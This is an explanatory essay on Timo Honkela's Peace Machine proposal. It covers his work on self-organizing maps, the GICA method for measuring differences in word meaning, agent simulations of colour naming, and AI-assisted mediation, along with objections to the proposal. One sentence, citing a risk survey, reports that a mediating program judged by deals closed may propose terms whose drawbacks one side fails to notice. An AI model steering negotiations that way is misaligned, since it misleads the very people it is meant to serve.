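# Timo Honkela's Peace Machine: AI for mutual understanding between people

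## Timo Honkela and the book Rauhankone

Timo Honkela (1962–2020) was a Finnish computer scientist who worked on machine learning and language for more than thirty years. Late in life he proposed that artificial intelligence could reduce conflict between people. He called the proposal the Peace Machine (*Rauhankone* in Finnish) and published a book of that name in 2017. The Peace Machine is a set of tools rather than one device. Some would help people understand each other's words, some would help them with their emotions, and others would help groups make fairer decisions.

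The idea starts from the observation that people use the same words in slightly different senses. By taking in everything a person said and wrote, a computer could gradually build a model of what that person means by each word. With such models for many people, it could show any two of them which words they understand differently. In the University of Helsinki's *A learning machine as a messenger of peace*, an article about his plans for the book, Honkela gave the word "fair" as an example. If one person feels that something is fair and another feels that it is not, he said, "we may not actually disagree on the matter"; the two may only be giving fairness different meanings. Suppose that two workers argue about whether a pay deal that gives everyone the same rise is fair, although both would vote for it. One calls it fair because to her the word means equal shares. The other calls it unfair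 because to him the word means reward according to effort, but he would vote for the deal anyway because it is simple.

Such a quarrel is a false disagreement. Honkela's machine would also address false agreement, in which people accept the same words but understand them differently. The University of Helsinki said the machine could help people avoid later arguments over what an agreement means.

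The "may" in Honkela's sentence is important because many people who quarrel over fairness do want different things, and understanding each other's meanings better would only make their conflict clearer. Honkela also did not expect quick results. He thought the technology for most of the parts basically existed already, but he still gave the project "one hundred years or so".

### From rules to neural networks

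Honkela began his first research in 1984, while at the University of Oulu, when he joined Kielikone ("language machine"), a project to let people query a database in ordinary Finnish. His curriculum vitae at the University of Art and Design Helsinki lists his topics on the project as semantic analysis and disambiguation (working out which sense a word has in a given sentence). This research did not deal with differences between speakers.

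Honkela returned to that system in the slides for a 2013 lecture, *Lessons learned in computational modeling of language learning and conceptual change*. His example was a question about the turnover of the ten largest listed companies in forestry. The program first separated the stem of each word from its endings, which is a large task in Finnish. It then worked out which words depended on which others, turned that structure into a logical form, and turned that into a query the database software could run. The system was entirely rule-based and took several dozen person-years to develop.

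Honkela concluded from the work that a program for handling language on a large scale would need a vast amount of knowledge, and that logical symbols alone did not seem able to represent it. By 1990 he was lecturing on neural networks as models of meaning, and that year he moved to VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland.

*Connectionism and Linguistics*, an article he wrote there in the early 1990s, explains the second conclusion in detail. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple linked units. The older method could record that a certain thing is a brick, is red and is a toy by drawing labelled links between labelled points. The word "big" is hard to represent this way because no fixed line separates big things from the rest. A child and an adult draw the line in different places, and it shifts with the context.

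Honkela's longer example concerns a boy who tells his mother that he will be home at two o'clock and arrives at about three. She is furious in one version of the story and delighted in another. If she had thought of two in the afternoon and he of two in the morning, the old symbolic methods could easily describe the mix-up as a choice between two separate meanings. Honkela thought that differences in how precisely people understand the same phrase were more challenging and possibly more common. One person may take "at two o'clock" to mean any time from one to three, while another takes it to mean a much shorter period. The range also depends on the occasion, since people take the phrase more strictly when a train is leaving.

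He called this variation between people the subjectivity of meaning. Over many years people learn to allow for some of it, but in conversation they often have no chance to check what the other person meant. Honkela suggested that a neural network could represent each person's interpretation as a pattern of activity, and that two people have a basis for mutual understanding when their patterns are similar enough. In a footnote, written about 25 years before the book, he added that such differences matter in many areas of life, "not to mention the questions of war and peace".

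### The self-organizing map

He chose the self-organizing map, a type of neural network that Teuvo Kohonen of Helsinki University of Technology had introduced in the early 1980s. The most widely used networks of the time learned from examples labeled with correct answers. Kohonen's map doesn't need such labels, so it can be used where nobody can supply them. Honkela counted matters of subjectivity among these cases. For example, nobody can supply a correct answer for what "big" means to a particular person.

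In *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map*, an excerpt from his dissertation, Honkela pictures the network as a sheet of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, which may be random at the start. Colours make a convenient example because a computer can store a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The program takes one colour, say chocolate (210, 105, 30), and finds the cell whose numbers are closest to it. It then moves that cell's numbers a small part of the way towards the colour. If the cell holds (200, 100, 50), a step of one tenth changes its numbers to (201, 100.5, 48). The program also moves the numbers in the surrounding cells towards the same colour, then repeats the process with the next colour.

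The program replaces the numbers m in each cell near the winner with m + α(x − m), where x is the input and α is the step size. Both the neighbourhood and α start large and shrink, so the map's broad layout forms first and its details later. After many rounds, similar colours lie near one another on the sheet, even though nobody specified which colours are similar.

Words are harder to map because they are not numbers and their spelling is a poor guide to their meaning. For example, "window" looks like "widow" but has more to do with "glass". Helge Ritter and Kohonen had shown in 1989 how to get around this by describing a word through its surroundings. The program gives each word a code of random numbers, then averages the codes of the words that appear near it in a text. Words with similar surroundings get similar averages, so the map places them close together.

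Honkela, Ville Pulkki and Kohonen applied the method to an English translation of the Grimms' fairy tales, and presented the work in Paris in October 1995. They mapped the 150 most common words in the tales. *Learning to Understand* (Honkela, 1997) describes the result. Verbs occupied an area at the top of the map, and nouns were in the opposite corner. The modal verbs (words such as "can" and "must") had their own area. Nouns for living and lifeless things formed separate clusters. The researchers had given the program no word classes in advance, so the order came entirely from the contexts in which the words appeared in the text.

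Most of that order is grammatical, and the vocabulary was only 150 frequent words. Honkela himself thought the experiment would be more realistic if the program also had pictures to connect with the words. Still, the experiment showed that a machine could learn something about how words are used without anyone writing rules for it, which was what he needed after Kielikone.

The Grimm map's bigger limitation as a step towards a Peace Machine is that it gives each word one position, averaged over the whole text, which hides any variation in how the word is used. It also doesn't represent the speaker. It can show that two nouns are used in similar ways in the tales, but not that two readers understand one of them differently.

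Since the early 1990s, Honkela had been working on a remedy, which was to give the map the word, the situation it applies to, and the identity of the person who used it. Two people may divide a single scale, such as size, among a few words but put the borders between the words in different places because they have had different experiences. A map with all three inputs could represent both divisions, and a system built on it could learn where they differ. Honkela expected some differences to remain, because people have limited time to bring their meanings closer and often lack a shared situation to point at. He also expected abstract concepts, such as "fair", to vary more from person to person than colours do, since people learn such concepts mostly through other people's descriptions.

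He defended his dissertation, *Self-Organizing Maps in Natural Language Processing*, on 12 December 1997. Its main application was WEBSOM, a system that laid out large collections of documents on a map for browsing. He already hoped that such methods would in the long run help prevent unnecessary misunderstandings.

### The making of the book

In *Timo Honkela*, a profile for a University of Helsinki series on humanists, Honkela lists the posts that followed. He was a professor at the University of Art and Design Helsinki until 2000 and then headed a company, Gurusoft, for two years. In 2003 he returned to Helsinki University of Technology, which later became part of Aalto University, and was chief research scientist there from 2006 to 2013. In those years he and his colleagues simulated how agents come to share words, and developed GICA, a method for measuring how individuals differ in their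 use of concepts. The 2013 lecture slides list "fair", "good", "democratic" and "sustainable" among words with subjective meanings. On his Aalto home page, *Timo Honkela*, he traced such differences to people's different lives and what they learn.

On 1 January 2014 he became a professor at the University of Helsinki, in a post for digital materials research shared with the National Library of Finland. Later that year doctors diagnosed him with incurable brain cancer. He had an operation in December and returned to work in autumn 2015. He decided to finish a book about the Peace Machine while he could.

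Members of the public helped to pay for the book. Contributions came in quickly during the first week and a half of the appeal, which pleasantly surprised Mika Pantzar, a research professor at the National Consumer Research Centre who had long worked with Honkela and supported the project. The University of Helsinki reported that Pantzar hoped Honkela could soon start writing, and that he compared Honkela to Socrates for his habit of asking strange questions. News media covered the idea before the book came out. The Helsinki Language Technology group, at Honkela's university, pointed its readers to a piece by Al Jazeera and to an interview on Finnish television on 1 June 2017.

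The Finnish publisher Gaudeamus released the 285-page *Rauhankone* in October 2017. Its subtitle, *Tekoälytutkijan testamentti*, means "an AI researcher's testament". Honkela's literary agents gave foreign publishers a different subtitle, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for World Peace", which promises much more and leaves out the author. The Finnish subtitle suits the book better, since Honkela combined the proposal with the story of his own life. Ahlback Agency's *The Peace Machine* begins its account of the book with his childhood. His mother killed herself in 1971, when he was eight, and his father, already traumatised by the Second World War, brought him up alone. The boy turned to reading to try to make sense of the world.

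When Honkela was planning the book, he spoke of a machine with five to seven elements. *The Peace Machine Concept by Timo Honkela*, which the Finnish Institute in Japan published with a summary of the book in English and Japanese, groups the proposal into three themes, communication, emotions and society. The work on maps and meanings belongs to communication. For emotions and society, Honkela had to go well beyond the research he was known for.

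Pekka Haavisto, a Finnish member of parliament who was then president of the European Institute of Peace, was one of two other people who wrote in support of the idea. In a short address to the reader, he imagined the machine helping the parties to a conflict find the best solution, advising the UN Security Council, or serving as a phone app for everyday quarrels. The phone app seems well suited to the quarrel over "fair", but it is much less obvious that a method for spotting differences in word use would work in the Security Council, where states often know very well what the others mean.

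Donald Wunsch, an electrical engineer at Missouri University of Science and Technology, contributed the chapter *How Can a Machine Promote Peace?* (2017) to the book. In an endorsement printed in Ahlback Agency's *French rights sold to The Peace Machine by Timo Honkela*, he called the Peace Machine "a lovely hope" and then "the most likely outcome", but gave no reason for the second judgement. Honkela was less confident. He believed that good uses of artificial intelligence exist, and that people and societies have to choose whether to adopt them.

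He kept working on the first theme after the book. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* ("The different approaches of the disciplines"), Honkela (2020) calls it meaning negotiation, the process by which people who use words differently find out how they differ and move towards a shared use. He thought computers had become better placed to help with it as more text, and more information about each text's setting, became available. Fairness is again his example. Asking people whether something is fair is not enough to find out whether it is, he wrote, because the word refers to a somewhat different thing for each of them. He took those differences seriously without concluding that anything goes, since he thought researchers could study subjectivity exactly.

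In the same article, Honkela reconsidered the rule-based approach he had given up around 1990. He argued that a machine cannot arrive at laws and moral principles simply by learning from what people do, and that the old rule-based systems cannot handle the complicated relation between a rule and the world. He hoped the Peace Machine would help bring the themes of the UN's declaration of human rights closer to reality across the world. He died in May 2020, a few months after the article appeared.

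## How Honkela measured differences in meaning

Honkela's case for the Peace Machine depends on the idea that a word can mean different things to different people. In *Conceptual Autonomy of Agents*, Honkela (2009) applied this idea to every word and every speaker, at least to some degree. Some variation in meaning is harmless. "Red" means a different colour in "red wine" than in "red shirt", but English speakers all make much the same adjustment. The differences that matter for the Peace Machine are those that remain when two people use a word in the same context.

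Honkela doubted that agreeing on definitions in advance would be enough to resolve differences in meaning, since nobody can guarantee that everyone will understand a standard expression the same way in every situation. He concluded that people and programs would still need to negotiate meanings as they went along.

### False agreement and false disagreement

*GICA*, an Aalto University page where Honkela's research group describes its method, traces misunderstandings to the way people learn language. People learn words over many years in particular settings, and they understand each other to the extent that those settings overlap. Where the settings differ, people can reach false agreement. For example, two flatmates may agree to keep the kitchen clean when one means leaving no dirty dishes in the sink overnight and the other means mopping the floor every day.

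False disagreement can arise in the same way. Suppose two parents argue about whether their son needs more discipline. The mother means a fixed bedtime and homework before games. The father takes "discipline" to mean punishment, so he objects and says the boy needs a steady routine, by which he means the same two rules.

False agreement is probably harder to notice, because a quarrel gives people a reason to ask what the other meant. The slides of Honkela's 2013 lecture include part of a diagram by the researchers Merenluoto and Lehtinen on how people change their concepts. In the diagram, experiencing conflict makes a learner less certain and can lead to change, while a learner who wrongly believes they understand stays certain and becomes less sensitive to signs of a problem.

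### The 2008 model of communication

Honkela wanted a formal account of how two people with different concepts manage to communicate at all. Information theory didn't provide one. It measures how accurately a message gets through, and Warren Weaver, who helped to popularise the theory in 1949, treated the question of whether the receiver understands what the sender meant as a separate problem. Honkela, Kononen and colleagues (2008), in *Simulating processes of concept formation and communication*, proposed a framework for that second problem. It describes each agent, which may be a person or a program, with the following parts:

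- C_i is the concept space of agent i, a geometric space in which similar things lie close together.
- S_i is the agent's vocabulary, a set of separate words.
- ξ_i is a mapping from the agent's words to points in its concept space.
- φ_i is a mapping from the agent's words to signals, such as sounds. Its inverse, φ_i⁻¹, turns signals back into words.

The framework also has a distance, λ, which compares a point in one agent's concept space with a point in another's.

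Suppose Anna and Ben are looking at a turquoise car. Anna's perception of the car is a point f₁ in her concept space C₁. She chooses the word "blue" for that point, and her mapping φ₁ turns the word into a sound. Ben hears the sound, and φ₂⁻¹ turns it into the word "blue" in his vocabulary. His mapping ξ₂ then takes the word to a point in his concept space C₂. The exchange succeeds if that point is close enough to f₂, Ben's own perception of the car. If Ben uses "blue" only for darker colours and would call this car green, the two points are too far apart and the exchange fails.

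The test takes place entirely on Ben's side and doesn't compare his "blue" with Anna's, so the two could succeed with this car and fail with the next one, which is slightly greener. To compare the two blues directly, somebody would have to look into both concept spaces and measure positions in them on the same scale. A researcher who has programmed both agents can do that, but it is much harder with people. Honkela's later method is largely a way around this difficulty.

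The 2008 article, published in an economics journal, discussed what subjective concepts mean for economics. In his 2009 lecture, Honkela noted that the usual treatment of uncertainty in decision making ignores the uncertainty that arises because people have different concepts. A buyer may know how likely it is that the seller would call a flat "quiet" and still not know how much noise to expect.

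### Simulated agents learn colour words

Lindh-Knuutila, Honkela and Lagus (2006) had already tested a simple case in *Simulating Meaning Negotiation Using Observational Language Games*. They gave each simulated agent a self-organizing map of 16 by 12 cells as its concept space and trained the map on the 10,000 pixels of a picture made for that agent. The pictures showed ellipses and rectangles in eight colours (black, blue, green, cyan, red, magenta, yellow and white), with random noise added to vary the shades of each colour. The maps stayed fixed after training, and the agents did not yet have any words.

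The agents learned words by playing a game. In each round the program picked two agents at random, made one the speaker, and showed both the same patch of colour. The speaker found the cell on its map that best matched the colour and looked for words attached to that cell or to nearby cells, up to a distance called the search radius. It used the word with the best score from earlier rounds, or invented one, such as "bihi", if it found none. The hearer collected all the words around its own best-matching cell, and the round counted as a success if the speaker's word was among them. Success raised the word's score with both agents. After a failure, the speaker lowered the word's score and the hearer attached the word to its own best-matching cell, so it would recognise the word next time.

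The researchers tried populations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 agents and ran ten simulations of 5,000 games for each size, with a search radius of 2. With ten agents, the success rate over the latest hundred games reached 0.9 after about 1,250 games. Smaller groups reached that rate sooner. The researchers also measured coherence, the share of agents that prefer the most popular word for a colour, averaged over everything the agents had to name. It reached 0.86 with ten agents and at least 0.9 in the smaller groups, so the agents developed a largely shared vocabulary without anyone giving them one.

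A third measure, specificity, falls when one word names several things. If there are n things to name, and f_k of them share the word used for thing k, an agent's specificity is

(n² − Σf_k) / (n² − n).

Specificity is 1 when each of the eight colours has its own word, 0 when one word covers all eight, and 0.25 when one word covers seven colours and another covers the eighth. In the main runs, specificity passed 0.9 within 250 games, so the agents were nearly always using different words for different colours.

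The researchers then changed the search radius in populations of six agents. On their hexagonal grid, a radius of 2 covers at most 19 of the 192 cells, while a radius of 4 covers up to 61, nearly a third of the map. With the larger radius, specificity rose to about 0.4, then fell to about 0.3 as the games went on and a couple of words came to dominate. On one agent's map, "bihi" labelled almost everything. Yet the agents still succeeded in nearly all their games, and coherence was also high.

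This is because both agents can see the colour before anyone speaks. The hearer doesn't need the word to know what the speaker is looking at, so a word that fits everything never fails. Lindh-Knuutila and colleagues suggested a guessing game as a further test. The hearer would see several objects and have to work out which one the speaker means, so "bihi" would be useless.

Much human conversation resembles the easier game. If colleagues are all looking at the same plan and all call it fair, the conversation goes well even if they would disagree about which of the next ten plans are fair. Their success therefore doesn't prove that they share the distinction between fair and unfair. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) similarly argues that people can coordinate without having the same concepts. It even disputes the philosopher Diego Marconi's view that, although knowledge of words varies with expertise,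 everyone understands a few everyday words, such as "spoon", in much the same way.

The simulation models only part of meaning negotiation. All the agents had learned from the same eight colours, so their concepts were nearly the same from the start, and because the maps were fixed, the concepts could not change afterwards. The agents settled on labels for distinctions they already shared. The Peace Machine would have to find where people's distinctions differ and deal with those differences.

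### Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis

In a December 2010 technical report, Honkela and five colleagues described GICA, a method for measuring differences in meaning between real people. Nobody can inspect a person's concept space, so the researcher asks everyone the same questions and compares their answers.

The researcher first chooses the people to study (the subjects), the words to compare (the objects) and a list of contexts in which the words might matter. The data can come from a survey, in which each person rates how strongly each word goes with each context, or from text mining, in which a program counts how often each person uses each word near a context word. The result is a three-dimensional table called the subject-object-context tensor. Its entry x_ijk records how strongly person i links word j to context k. Unlike the Grimm map, this table has a dimension for individuals.

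Most methods of analysis need a table with rows and columns, so the researcher next flattens the tensor. Ten people, four words and twenty contexts give 800 numbers. The researcher can arrange them as 40 rows of 20, with one row for each person's version of each word. This could reveal that one person's "fair" is closer to a second person's "equal" than to the second person's "fair". To compare people overall, the researcher can use 10 rows of 80 instead. A self-organizing map or a similar technique then lays the rows out on a plane, and the researcher looks for groups.

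A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Three people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they link "fair" to three contexts.

| | Equal shares | Reward for effort | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mikko | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sara | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Aino and Mikko differ by 3 points in every column, so the distance between them is √(3² + 3² + 3²) = √27, or about 5.2. That is far apart, since the largest distance possible with three such ratings is about 6.9. Aino and Sara are only 1.4 apart. A map would place Aino and Sara close together and Mikko far from both.

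People use rating scales differently, and this can affect the distance. Someone who answers (5, 4, 5) is 3.5 away from someone who answers (3, 2, 3), although both rank the contexts in the same order. Subtracting each person's average rating removes that difference entirely. It leaves Aino and Mikko 4.9 apart, so their gap is not only due to one of them giving higher ratings overall.

A more serious limitation is that a mediator can't use the distance alone to tell a false disagreement from a real one. Mikko may rate reward for effort highly because that is what the word "fair" means to him, or because he thinks effort ought to decide pay. To find out which, the mediator would also have to ask each of them what they want a pay deal to contain, without using the word "fair". GICA measures differences in how people connect words, but false agreement and false disagreement also depend on people's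 opinions, which have to be measured separately.

### The two case studies

Honkela and five colleagues tried the method on two sets of data in a 2012 conference paper, *Subjects on objects in contexts*. The first came from a survey in October 2010, in which people at a camp in Vierumäki, Finland, rated concepts related to wellbeing in various contexts on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare individuals directly. Camp participants are not a sample of the public, so the survey is better evidence that the method can be carried out than of how much people in general differ over wellbeing.

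Surveys of this kind also get long quickly. Testing four words in twenty contexts takes 80 ratings per person, and a machine that covered the vocabulary of a real dispute would need many more.

In their other case, the researchers used text mining instead of a questionnaire. They treated US presidents as the subjects and analyzed their State of the Union addresses to Congress. A program counted how often each president used a word such as "health" within a window of 30 words around each context word. If one president mostly said "health" near "insurance" and another mostly near "disease", the two would be far apart on the map.

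Such a gap may have little to do with what the presidents understood by "health". A president with an insurance bill before Congress will talk about insurance, and speechwriters draft much of the text. The counts mix differences in meaning with differences in topic, whereas a survey holds the topics constant. This is a particular problem for the Peace Machine because Honkela hoped it would build its models from what people say and write.

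Neither case involved people in a dispute, but the researchers listed conflict resolution as a possible use of GICA, along with teaching, public planning and company mergers.

Honkela thought the problem also affects ordinary surveys and the statistics built on them. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* he pointed out that researchers state their hypotheses in words, so a statistical test of whether people find something fair may look far more exact than it is. Asking everyone the question in the same words doesn't solve this. Some survey researchers have argued that strict standard wording can make interpretations less uniform, because interviewers can't explain what a question means.

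The same objection applies to GICA, because its contexts are themselves words. If Aino and Mikko understand "need" differently, their ratings for it are not really comparable. One solution is to link words to something other than words. Honkela and Klaus Förger did this by linking verbs such as "walk", "run" and "jog" to recordings of human movement, each described by 602 numbers. Two people can watch the same recording and say whether it shows jogging. Fairness can't be recorded this way, and the nearest substitute would probably be a set of concrete cases, such as specific ways to divide a given sum of money.

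### Later evidence and newer methods

Other researchers have since provided better evidence that differences in meaning are common. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar various things are and which features they have. They grouped the answers with a method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, then used a statistical tool from ecology to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population. They found that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions of their meaning. People also tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their meanings. One would expect this belief to keep false agreement going.

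Honkela had expected the meanings of abstract words to vary more between people than those of concrete words, and *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* supports this. It compared 20 adults on 90 words, using their ratings and brain activity, and found that differences between individuals grow as words become more abstract. Twenty people are too few to show reliably how large the differences are in a whole population, but the result suggests that the vocabulary of political disputes is among the vocabulary people understand most differently.

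Evidence from written text has improved too. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *Semantic Variation in Online Communities of Practice*, measured how online communities use common words. Some shifts in meaning appeared across communities with related topics, while others were specific to one community and so did not depend on its topic. This partly answers the worry about the presidents, because it shows that a program can separate some differences in usage from differences in subject matter. However, the study compared groups, and a Peace Machine would need to make this separation for individuals.

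*Centroid analysis* (2026) reviews a study by Johns of texts by 500 Reddit users. Johns found that word meanings differed between users, but also between topics for the same user. A program that compares Aino's messages about her family with Mikko's messages about his job could therefore report a difference that would vanish if both wrote about the same thing.

*Centroid analysis* presents a way to infer how people represent a concept from the words they give in open-ended answers. A centroid is the average position of a set of points. If a program has a position for every word, it can average the positions of the words in a person's answer and treat the result as that person's version of the concept. When asked about fairness, Aino might answer "equal, same, share" and Mikko "earned, effort, deserve". Researchers can then compare their averages like the rows in GICA, without anyone having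 to choose the contexts beforehand.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 could make such measurements much easier by removing most of the labour that limited the Vierumäki survey. Unlike the Grimm map, a modern language model computes a new list of numbers for a word each time it occurs, based on the surrounding text. A researcher can collect these lists for two speakers and compare them topic by topic. A model can also read a long conversation and fill in the GICA table by estimating how strongly each speaker links "fair" to effort or need. Alternatively, it can interview people and ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear.

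Using a language model would not make the estimates correct. The model learns its positions for words from many people's writing, so it interprets "deserve" in Mikko's answer roughly as the average writer would. If Mikko also uses that word in an unusual way, the model will misplace his idea of fairness, and the error will not be visible in its output. The safest check is to show both people a few concrete pay deals and see whether the model can predict which ones each will call fair.

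## What the Peace Machine would do, and whether the argument for it holds

A program that can predict which pay deals Aino and Mikko will each call fair must still put the prediction to use. Hämäläinen and Honkela (2019), in *Co-Operation as an Asymmetric Form of Human-Computer Creativity*, sketched how the Peace Machine's programs might talk with their users. The themes of communication, emotions and society are broad. Honkela treated identity together with emotions, and counted democracy and the economy as part of society.

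### Words and emotions

The main tool for communication is meaning negotiation. In the quarrel over the pay deal, software could suggest a wording that both workers would take the same way. It could also put a message in terms the listener already uses. Hämäläinen and Honkela imagined a traveller who hates frozen yogurt. A program that knew this could describe a flight connection with long layovers as a "frozen yogurt route". The traveller might not understand this, so Hämäläinen and Honkela wanted the program to use its model of the user to estimate beforehand whether the phrase would work. They thought adapting to users in this way could greatly improve communication, but called this a hypothesis that still needed testing.

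Honkela proposed personal assistants that would help people deal with anger and fear. An assistant could train someone for a difficult conversation, help during it, or go through it with them afterwards. Much of the help would be with phrasing. "Take out the trash bin" and "The trash bin is quite smelly" can serve the same purpose at home but may have very different emotional effects. An assistant could also suggest starting with background matters and approaching the sensitive issue gradually, or changing the subject before someone loses their temper. Hämäläinen and Honkela warned that the other person might take a sudden change of subject as an insult. They also admitted that programs still had trouble with context, such as the setting. Depending on the household, the remark about the bin may be a joke or a reproach.

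### Meetings of a million people

Two people can ask each other what they mean, but a country has too many people for everyone to do this in one conversation. If a million people met and each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last nearly two years. Honkela proposed splitting such a meeting into many small ones, linked by computers, with machine translation between groups that speak different languages. In 100,000 groups of ten, everyone could speak for six minutes within an hour. Computers would then analyse the records of all the discussions. *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* (2017), a blog post about the book, mentions consultations with up to hundreds of millions of people.

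Language models now translate and summarise routinely, so the technical side looks much easier than it did in 2017. Deciding what the summary should say is harder. Suppose 60,000 of the groups ask for "fair taxes". A program that counts phrases would report a clear majority, but the agreement would be false, because some groups want the same rate for everyone and others want higher rates for the rich. Meaning negotiation therefore has to work before the million-person meeting can.

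### Multi-objective optimisation

Once the participants' wishes are clear, a computer could search for solutions that suit several parties. Honkela's method was multi-objective optimisation, which keeps a separate score for each aim or party, whereas ordinary optimisation maximises a single number, such as profit. The program looks for options where no party can do better without another doing worse.

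Suppose a restaurant owner and the neighbour upstairs are quarrelling about music. Each of them scores four arrangements from 0 to 10.

| Arrangement | Owner | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Music until midnight, no soundproofing (as now) | 4 | 3 |
| Music until one, with soundproofing | 6 | 5 |
| Music until three, with soundproofing | 10 | 2 |
| No music | 1 | 9 |

The program can try different combinations of soundproofing and music until one is better for both sides than the present arrangement, which it can then discard. This is the kind of win-win solution Honkela had in mind, but somebody had to think of soundproofing first. In *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen* ("A scientific and a humanistic perspective on AI research"), Honkela (2018) made a similar point about politics, where he thought choosing among the options on offer was no longer enough.

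The program can't discard any of the other three arrangements, because a move from one to another always makes somebody worse off. It needs another rule to choose among them. Music until three has the highest total, with 12 points, but multiplying the two scores, which favours balanced outcomes, puts music until one first, with 30. Choosing a rule means choosing an idea of fairness, and people already disagree about fairness.

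The parties also have a reason to misreport their scores. Under the highest-total rule, the neighbour can give music until three a score of 0 instead of 2. That option's total then falls to 10, and music until one wins with 11. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the risks AI poses to whole societies, notes a tension between fairness and successful negotiation when software mediates. For example, developers who judge a mediating program by how many deals it closes may end up with one that proposes terms with drawbacks that one side fails to notice.

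### Intentions and principles

Honkela thought that a machine that learns only from past data will reproduce the present, so it must also follow people's intentions and principles. Suppose an employer that has always paid women less than men for the same work trains a program on its past salary decisions. The program will recommend paying women less, and more data of the same kind will only make it reproduce those decisions more closely. Somebody has to give it a principle for what salaries should be, such as the right to equal pay for equal work in Article 23 of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

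This helps to explain why Honkela denied, in *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, that machines could learn laws and morals from behaviour alone. He had law and the study of religion particularly in mind. He didn't think rules were enough by themselves either. For example, before a program can apply the phrase "equal work" in Article 23, someone must decide whether a nurse's work is equal to a technician's, and no short list of rules settles that. Machine learning could help compare the jobs, while the principle would define the purpose of the comparison. Honkela's hope that AI would help bring the declaration's themes closer to reality depends on combining the two.

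According to the article, data about people is a poor guide to what they will do because their decisions don't follow the sort of laws physicists find. Honkela wrote that this makes predictive models of human affairs difficult and sometimes practically impossible to build.

In 2018 Honkela wrote that texts written hundreds or thousands of years ago can help, but values can't rest only on them. He wanted political and business leaders to seek advice from sociologists, historians, linguists and other experts on human communities. Such experts can advise on principles for a Peace Machine, but people who disagree about religion or property probably won't let them choose the principles.

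### The argument and its premises

Honkela's argument about meaning, which is the most distinctive part of the proposal, has five premises:

1. People mean different things by the same words.
2. These differences cause conflicts or prolong them.
3. Machines can detect the differences.
4. Showing people the differences helps.
5. People will accept the data collection that this requires.

The first premise is well supported, since Marti and colleagues found such differences even for common nouns. The other four are open to serious objections, most of which come from general scholarship and were not written in response to Honkela.

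### Misunderstanding as a cause of conflict

The second premise has some historical support. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in two languages. The Amharic text allowed the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, to deal with other powers through the Italian government, while the Italian text obliged him to. Italy used its version to claim Ethiopia as a protectorate, Menelik rejected the claim, and by 1895 the two countries were at war. A good translation program would have caught the difference before anyone signed. It might not have prevented the war, because Italy wanted control of Ethiopia and could have found another pretext.

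The hope of ending wars by clearing up misunderstandings is much older than Honkela's book. Nivala (2019), in *Onko tekoälyä olemassa?* ("Does artificial intelligence exist?"), remarked in passing that the book was a little like a promise by the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). Leibniz thought machines would end Europe's religious wars, because putting thought into mathematical form would prevent theological misunderstandings. Labuschagne and Heidema (2011), in *Leibniz to Lakoff*, describe the years he spent trying to invent a language for the purpose.

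The comparison doesn't fit Honkela's method well, because Leibniz wanted one exact language for everybody, whereas Honkela expected people to go on meaning different things and wanted to help them cope. It fits his diagnosis better. Catholics and Protestants disagreed about the authority of the pope, and their princes fought over land and church property. Most of these disputes would have continued even if both sides had defined every word the same way.

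The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how two states can understand each other's words and still fight. Suppose they dispute land worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

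Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a division. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and gains by bluffing. Another is the commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. A could then expect 80 from war, so it would refuse any division that left B more than 20. If the land matters mainly for the years after that, B does better by fighting now for its expected 30. A could promise not to use its new strength, and both sides would know exactly what the promise meant, but nobody could hold A to it.

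Software can help with part of this. *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021) reports on a project that analysed transcripts of peace dialogues to track how the parties' positions changed and to look for "zones of possible agreement", like the range from 50 to 70 in the example. Finding such a zone is useful if the parties don't know it exists, but it doesn't make A's promise more believable.

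Honkela partly answered this objection when he and Hämäläinen wrote that the Peace Machine focuses on negotiations "between any two or more people", not on those between nations or similar organisations. This narrower aim is much easier to defend. Business partners and divorcing parents also face commitment problems, but courts can enforce many of their agreements, so clearing up a misunderstanding is more likely to settle the matter. But the narrower aim greatly weakens the claim that the machine could bring about world peace, unless better relations between individuals eventually change how states behave.

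In his 2018 article, Honkela also questioned how much people's interests have to conflict. Writing about economic growth, he said that physical limits and zero-sum games, in which one side can only gain what the other loses, are not very relevant to a digital economy that trades in people's attention. His example was football, an industry built around something nobody needs to survive. This is a fair point about growth, but many wars are fought over land or control of a government, and economic growth doesn't create more of either.

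### Differences of meaning and differences of value

For the third premise, it is easier to detect that two people use a word differently than to tell whether they disagree only about the word. Suppose a delivery company and its drivers argue about whether the drivers are employees. The company means people who work fixed hours under a manager, and the drivers mean people who depend on one firm for their living. A program could correctly report that the two sides use "employee" in different senses. They would still disagree, because the law gives sick pay to employees, and whether the drivers get it depends on whose definition prevails.

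The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that in many moral and political disputes, people who seem to be arguing about facts are negotiating how to use a word, and they care about the outcome because of the effects of using it that way. On this view, a difference in meaning can itself be a difference in values. This applies especially clearly to "fair", Honkela's favourite example.

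Asking people what they want without using the disputed word would help here too. If the company and the drivers stop saying "employee", they still disagree about who should pay when a driver is ill. But this test works only if both sides answer honestly, and in negotiations they often have reasons not to.

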